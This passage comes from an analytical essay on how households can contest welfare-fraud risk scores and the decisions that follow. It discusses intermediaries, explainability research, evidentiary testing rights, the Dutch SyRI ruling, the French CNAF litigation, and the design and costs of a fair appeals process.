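Many people with good cases never bring a challenge. They depend on the agency for next month's rent and may worry that a complaint will bring another check. Jane, the Bristol claimant whose complaint the Independent Case Examiner upheld, went through further reviews of her claim. Nothing suggests that the DWP opened them because she complained, but another claimant who heard her story might still decide not to complain.

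It can be sensible not to dispute a mistaken demand when disputing it would cost more than paying it. Suppose a software fault leads an agency to demand £100 from each of 40 households, and disputing the demand would cost each household £120 in travel and lost wages. No household has a financial reason to object, although together they lose £4,000. An adviser who sees five of the letters can spot the fault and dispute the five demands together.

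In a 2024 study, researchers examined how people contest decisions about land ownership in rural India and affordable housing in American cities. People in both places needed an explanation of what had gone wrong, but this was not enough because they also faced serious barriers to using their rights. They relied on intermediaries such as charity workers and lawyers to overcome those barriers. The researchers compare this help to "accompaniment" in global health, where a helper supports a patient through whatever problems come up, for as long as they last. They also want public services to do more to prevent wrongful refusals, so that fewer people need such help. The study covered land and housing decisions rather than fraud investigations, but families flagged for fraud have at least as much reason to be afraid.

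If intermediaries do much of the contesting, agencies should design explanations for them too. Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026), in *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, did this with social counselors, who help clients deal with welfare agencies. In three stages, they analysed what counselors needed to know, turned those needs into requirements, and designed and tested rough and polished versions of a screen for contesting a welfare fraud detection system.

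The counselors gave priority to information about the procedure and to tools for exploring the model's predictions. They wanted explanations to be short, easy to understand and sensitive to clients' feelings. For example, Rotterdam's model gave some people a higher risk after a break-up, and a client who reads that her separation made her look like a fraudster may be too upset to take in the deadline for replying.

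Schmude and colleagues found that explanations helped counselors to identify grounds for a challenge and to talk to their clients. Conversational explanations let counselors ask whatever the case required. Human help remained crucial because a challenge involves the counselor, the client and the agency, and software can't negotiate with the agency. The project tested whether the design met counselors' needs, but not whether their clients win more often.

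Huang and Grote likewise warn agencies against treating counterfactual explanations alone as an easy solution. They propose giving people a caseworker to help them question a model.

### Whether better explanations make decisions contestable

The five kinds of dispute suggest that only some challenges require an explanation of the model, although *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025) reports that researchers widely regard explainability as a prerequisite for contesting a decision. To dispute an inference, a family has to know which facts the model relied on, and to correct a record, it needs to see its file. An appeal against a decision may need no explanation of the model, as with Ana Kovac's bank account. A complaint about unequal treatment needs figures for whole groups.

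Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that researchers and lawmakers have concentrated on explanations and neglected other reasons why challenges fail. A person may understand a decision but have no evidence to test it with. She may have the evidence but nowhere to submit it, or face a reviewer who follows no clear standards. Even if she wins, the outcome may not change. In Telangana, for example, officials accepted that they had wrongly matched Bismillah Bee's husband to a car owner, then refused her subsidised food on another ground.

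Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithms from 2012 to 2025, in fields including employment, credit, criminal justice and government benefits, to see which of these barriers matter. A case counted as a success if it ended in a judgment, court order or regulator's finding against the organisation, or a settlement of at least $50,000. The table shows how many of the resolved cases succeeded.

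| Explanation the person had received | With access to evidence | Without access to evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 34 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| Partial | 34 of 37 | 1 of 5 |
| None | 33 of 35 | 0 of 4 |

People with evidence nearly always won, whether or not they had received a good explanation. The four who had a detailed explanation but no evidence all lost.

These figures support the argument much less than they appear to. Only 13 of the cases in the table lacked evidence. Lawyers tend to turn down cases they can't prove, and organisations may settle when they know damaging documents are about to come out. Government agencies and well-funded groups had evidence in all 85 of their resolved cases, so access to evidence may partly reflect a litigant's resources. Stewart accepts that the pattern doesn't show that access causes success.

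Another problem is how the cases were sorted. Stewart, who coded all of them alone, recorded borderline cases as partial access if the people suing could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and as no access if their claims were vague. People with specific claims are more likely to win anyway, so part of the link between evidence and success comes from how access was defined. The safest conclusion is that the few people who had good explanations but nothing else did not win.

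### A right to test the model

Stewart proposes evidentiary rights that would let people check the data used in their case, compare it with similar cases and test the system before they go to court. Testing differs from a counterfactual explanation because the affected person chooses what to change. They would have 30 days to request access and could then try up to 50 variations on the version of the model that scored them. If a change that should make no difference moved them across the threshold, the agency would have to justify the difference, even if a human made the decision. The agency would have to explain the score if the score influenced the decision-maker, and otherwise explain why it uses one.

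With this right, the invented family's adviser could enter two addresses instead of three and see the score fall from 0.587 to 0.488. This would give the family proof that the duplicate entry caused the flag.

The limit of 50 tests is meant to stop people from working out the whole model, and it probably would for Rotterdam's model of 500 decision trees. But the tests would return exact scores, and 16 exact scores can be enough to reveal every weight in a small additive model. The models that are easiest to explain are therefore also the easiest to copy. Stewart would allow access to fraud models only through licensed representatives, which reduces this risk. An agency could reduce it further by returning only "flagged" or "not flagged".

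People also need evidence about how well the system performs. If a tribunal knew that only 9% of an agency's flags were right, it could refuse to give a flag any weight. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), a study of public defenders who face AI evidence in court, treats performance evaluations as concrete evidence that can be used in a challenge. It also mentions interviews with Amsterdam civil servants, which found that citizens can struggle to understand such figures. This is another reason to give the figures to advisers, and to write "nine in a hundred" instead of "lift of 3".

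### The SyRI judgment

Some faults are too large for any one household to challenge. The Dutch system SyRI (System Risk Indication) let municipalities and national agencies combine up to 17 categories of personal data, including records on work, benefits, taxes, housing and debts. Software compared the combined records with a risk model, and analysts reported people who seemed worth investigating for benefit, tax or labour fraud. Authorities used SyRI in whole neighbourhoods, mostly poor ones, and had no duty to tell residents about risk reports on them.

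Civil rights groups, a trade union and two writers sued the state. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that the government may use new technology to fight fraud. But the government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, so the court could not check how the system worked or whether it discriminated. It held that the law was not transparent or verifiable enough to strike a fair balance between preventing fraud and protecting privacy. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

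The claimants won without proving that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone. They could not have proved it because the government kept the necessary information secret, and the court counted that secrecy against the government.

The ruling removed the legal basis for one system but left others running. The Dutch tax authority kept using its childcare benefits model until July 2020, and Rotterdam kept ranking its welfare recipients until 2021. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a law, which critics call "Super SyRI", that lets groups of authorities pool data to fight crime and fraud. Opponents of the law could cite the judgment in court, but someone would have to bring a new case.

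### The French case against the CNAF's scores

In France, the family benefits agency, the CNAF, gives a score to millions of households. On 15 October 2024, La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the agency's refusal to withdraw the score. The agency had refused implicitly, because French law can treat an authority's silence as a refusal. La Quadrature du Net's *Requête introductive d'instance* sets out the original case.

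They argue that the scoring involves too much surveillance and that it discriminates. In its reply brief, La Quadrature du Net argues that targeting single-parent families is direct discrimination by sex. Most single parents are women, so a court might more naturally treat this as indirect discrimination, which an agency can sometimes justify. Direct discrimination is much harder to justify, so the agency's defence depends heavily on which kind the court finds.

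Ten more organisations joined in January 2026. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), the coalition wants the French court to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, whose answer would apply across Europe. France's independent rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, has also made submissions. By February 2026 the court had not ruled, but the written stage was closing and SAF, the lawyers' union in the coalition, expected a hearing that spring.

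The CNAF began using a new model in January 2026, while the case was under way, and published the new model's code on 15 January. Five days later, it filed a brief that still defended keeping the current code secret, as La Quadrature du Net pointed out to the court. On 28 January the coalition had to ask separately for the code of the 2018 version, which the agency no longer used but had been using when it refused to withdraw the scoring. According to La Quadrature du Net (2026), the coalition had received no answer by its next filing. An agency that replaces its model every few years could always leave litigants challenging an outdated version, so a court should be able to order it to preserve and disclose the version in dispute.

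Officials clearly had litigation in mind, although the timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit caused the changes. In November 2025 the agency's ethics working group discussed the high risk of lawsuits over such models across Europe. According to its minutes, published by CNAF (2025), the Council of Europe has encouraged agencies since 2017 to give up targeting models, which would mean selecting people at random or justifying the targeting very rigorously. The group concluded that the agency would find it hard to avoid a debate about random checks. The CNAF also has a charter on algorithms and an ethics committee that includes claimants' associations and outside experts. These could help claimants without a court order, though neither gives an individual household a way to contest its score.

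Partial results like these are common. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 challenges to AI systems and found that successes were often incomplete, narrow or reversible. Institutions denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted ways to complain, defended the algorithm, avoided scrutiny, or delayed and made small concessions. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency played down the harm when it said that a wrongful selection was not a disadvantage. The paper selected well-documented cases, so its findings don't show how often challenges succeed in general.

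Pi and colleagues advise challengers to argue about procedural rights as well as technical faults, as the SyRI claimants did. They also advise challengers to treat the period after a victory as a separate stage and keep up the pressure. For the French coalition, that would mean checking whether single parents fare better under the new model than under the old one.

### A workable process

An agency could give households a fair way to challenge a flag without rebuilding its whole appeals system, starting with the letter that asks for documents. That letter should state that a model selected the case or, if the list mixes model-selected and randomly drawn cases, that the case was selected in one of those two ways. It should also state that selection is not evidence of wrongdoing and explain how to get help and see the file. If an officer later changes the benefit, the decision letter should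 state what part the flag played.

Payments should normally continue until the challenge is over. Suppose 100 households dispute decisions to end a benefit of £900 a month, and the officers were right in 80 of the cases. If a review takes one month and the agency can recover two-thirds of what it overpays, continuing the payments will cost it £24,000, or £300 for each of the 80 ineligible households. Stopping them would do £30,000 of harm to the 20 eligible households, using the earlier figure of £1,500 each. American food assistance works roughly this way. A household that asks for a hearing promptly can usually keep its benefit until the decision, but has to repay the difference if it loses.

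The agency should have to prove that a claimant broke a rule. *Conceptualising Contestability* notes that Robodebt reversed this burden by making people disprove debts that a formula had produced. Claimants should still supply documents that only they have.

The person who reviews the decision should be new to the case and should not see the score, just as the DWP's caseworkers on advances do not. If the household also disputes the flag, a different member of staff should therefore examine the score and the records behind it.

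Households and the agency both need deadlines. A household might have one month to challenge a decision, with more time for illness or another good reason. The agency might have ten working days to correct a record and 30 days to review a decision. If it misses the review deadline, it should restore the benefit until the review is finished, unless it has strong evidence of identity theft.

Free, independent help should be available from the first letter. In France, Espace de droits, a website created by Changer de Cap and two charitable foundations, offers free tools for appealing, requesting explanations and getting access to data. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that agencies could use AI to tell claimants about deadlines and what evidence would strengthen their case, which could help people who can't afford a lawyer. But an agency would have an interest in discouraging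 appeals, so the tool would need protection against manipulation from within the agency. It would also need checks for invented answers, and would be little use to someone afraid to log in. Publicly funded independent advisers would reach more of those people.

After a successful challenge, the agency should look for other cases with the same error. If the register lists "12 Mill Road" and "Flat 2, 12 Mill Road" as separate homes, staff can search for every household with the same kind of duplicate address, recalculate the scores and reopen any decisions that depended on them. Telangana's re-verification of cancelled food cards mostly reached people who applied, which left out those who had given up or moved away. The agency should also correct the outcome in its training data. Otherwise it will train the next model on the original refusal, which labels an honest family as fraudulent.

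### Objections from agencies

Agencies have to pay for all this, and Schmude (2025), in *Explainability and Contestability for the Responsible Use of Public Sector AI*, accepts that challenges can create an excessive administrative load. The size of that load depends on how often officers are wrong. In an earlier version of the invented example, officers took action against 127 flagged households, of which 36 were irregular. If half of the 127 challenged the result at £200 a case, the agency would spend about £12,800. The 36 correct findings are worth £72,000 before deducting the cost of the checks. An agency whose officers made fewer mistakes would face fewer challenges, so part of the expense results from the agency's own errors, which families would otherwise bear.

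A challenge need not delay the agency's work on a flag. The officer can keep asking for documents while another member of staff looks at a disputed address, and only a change to the benefit has to wait. Correcting the address early may even make the rest of the check unnecessary. But slow reviews make continued payment more expensive for the agency. If the reviews in the example took three months instead of one, the agency's losses would rise from £24,000 to £72,000. It should therefore hire enough reviewers before it sends out more flags.

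Some people will abuse the process by filing hopeless challenges to keep receiving payments. Quick decisions and the duty to repay make this less attractive, but they won't deter someone who plans to disappear. In such cases, the agency could ask an independent reviewer to approve an early suspension if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise lose money it could not recover. Fraudsters might also use challenges to learn how the model works, which is another reason to leave exact scores out of the letters.
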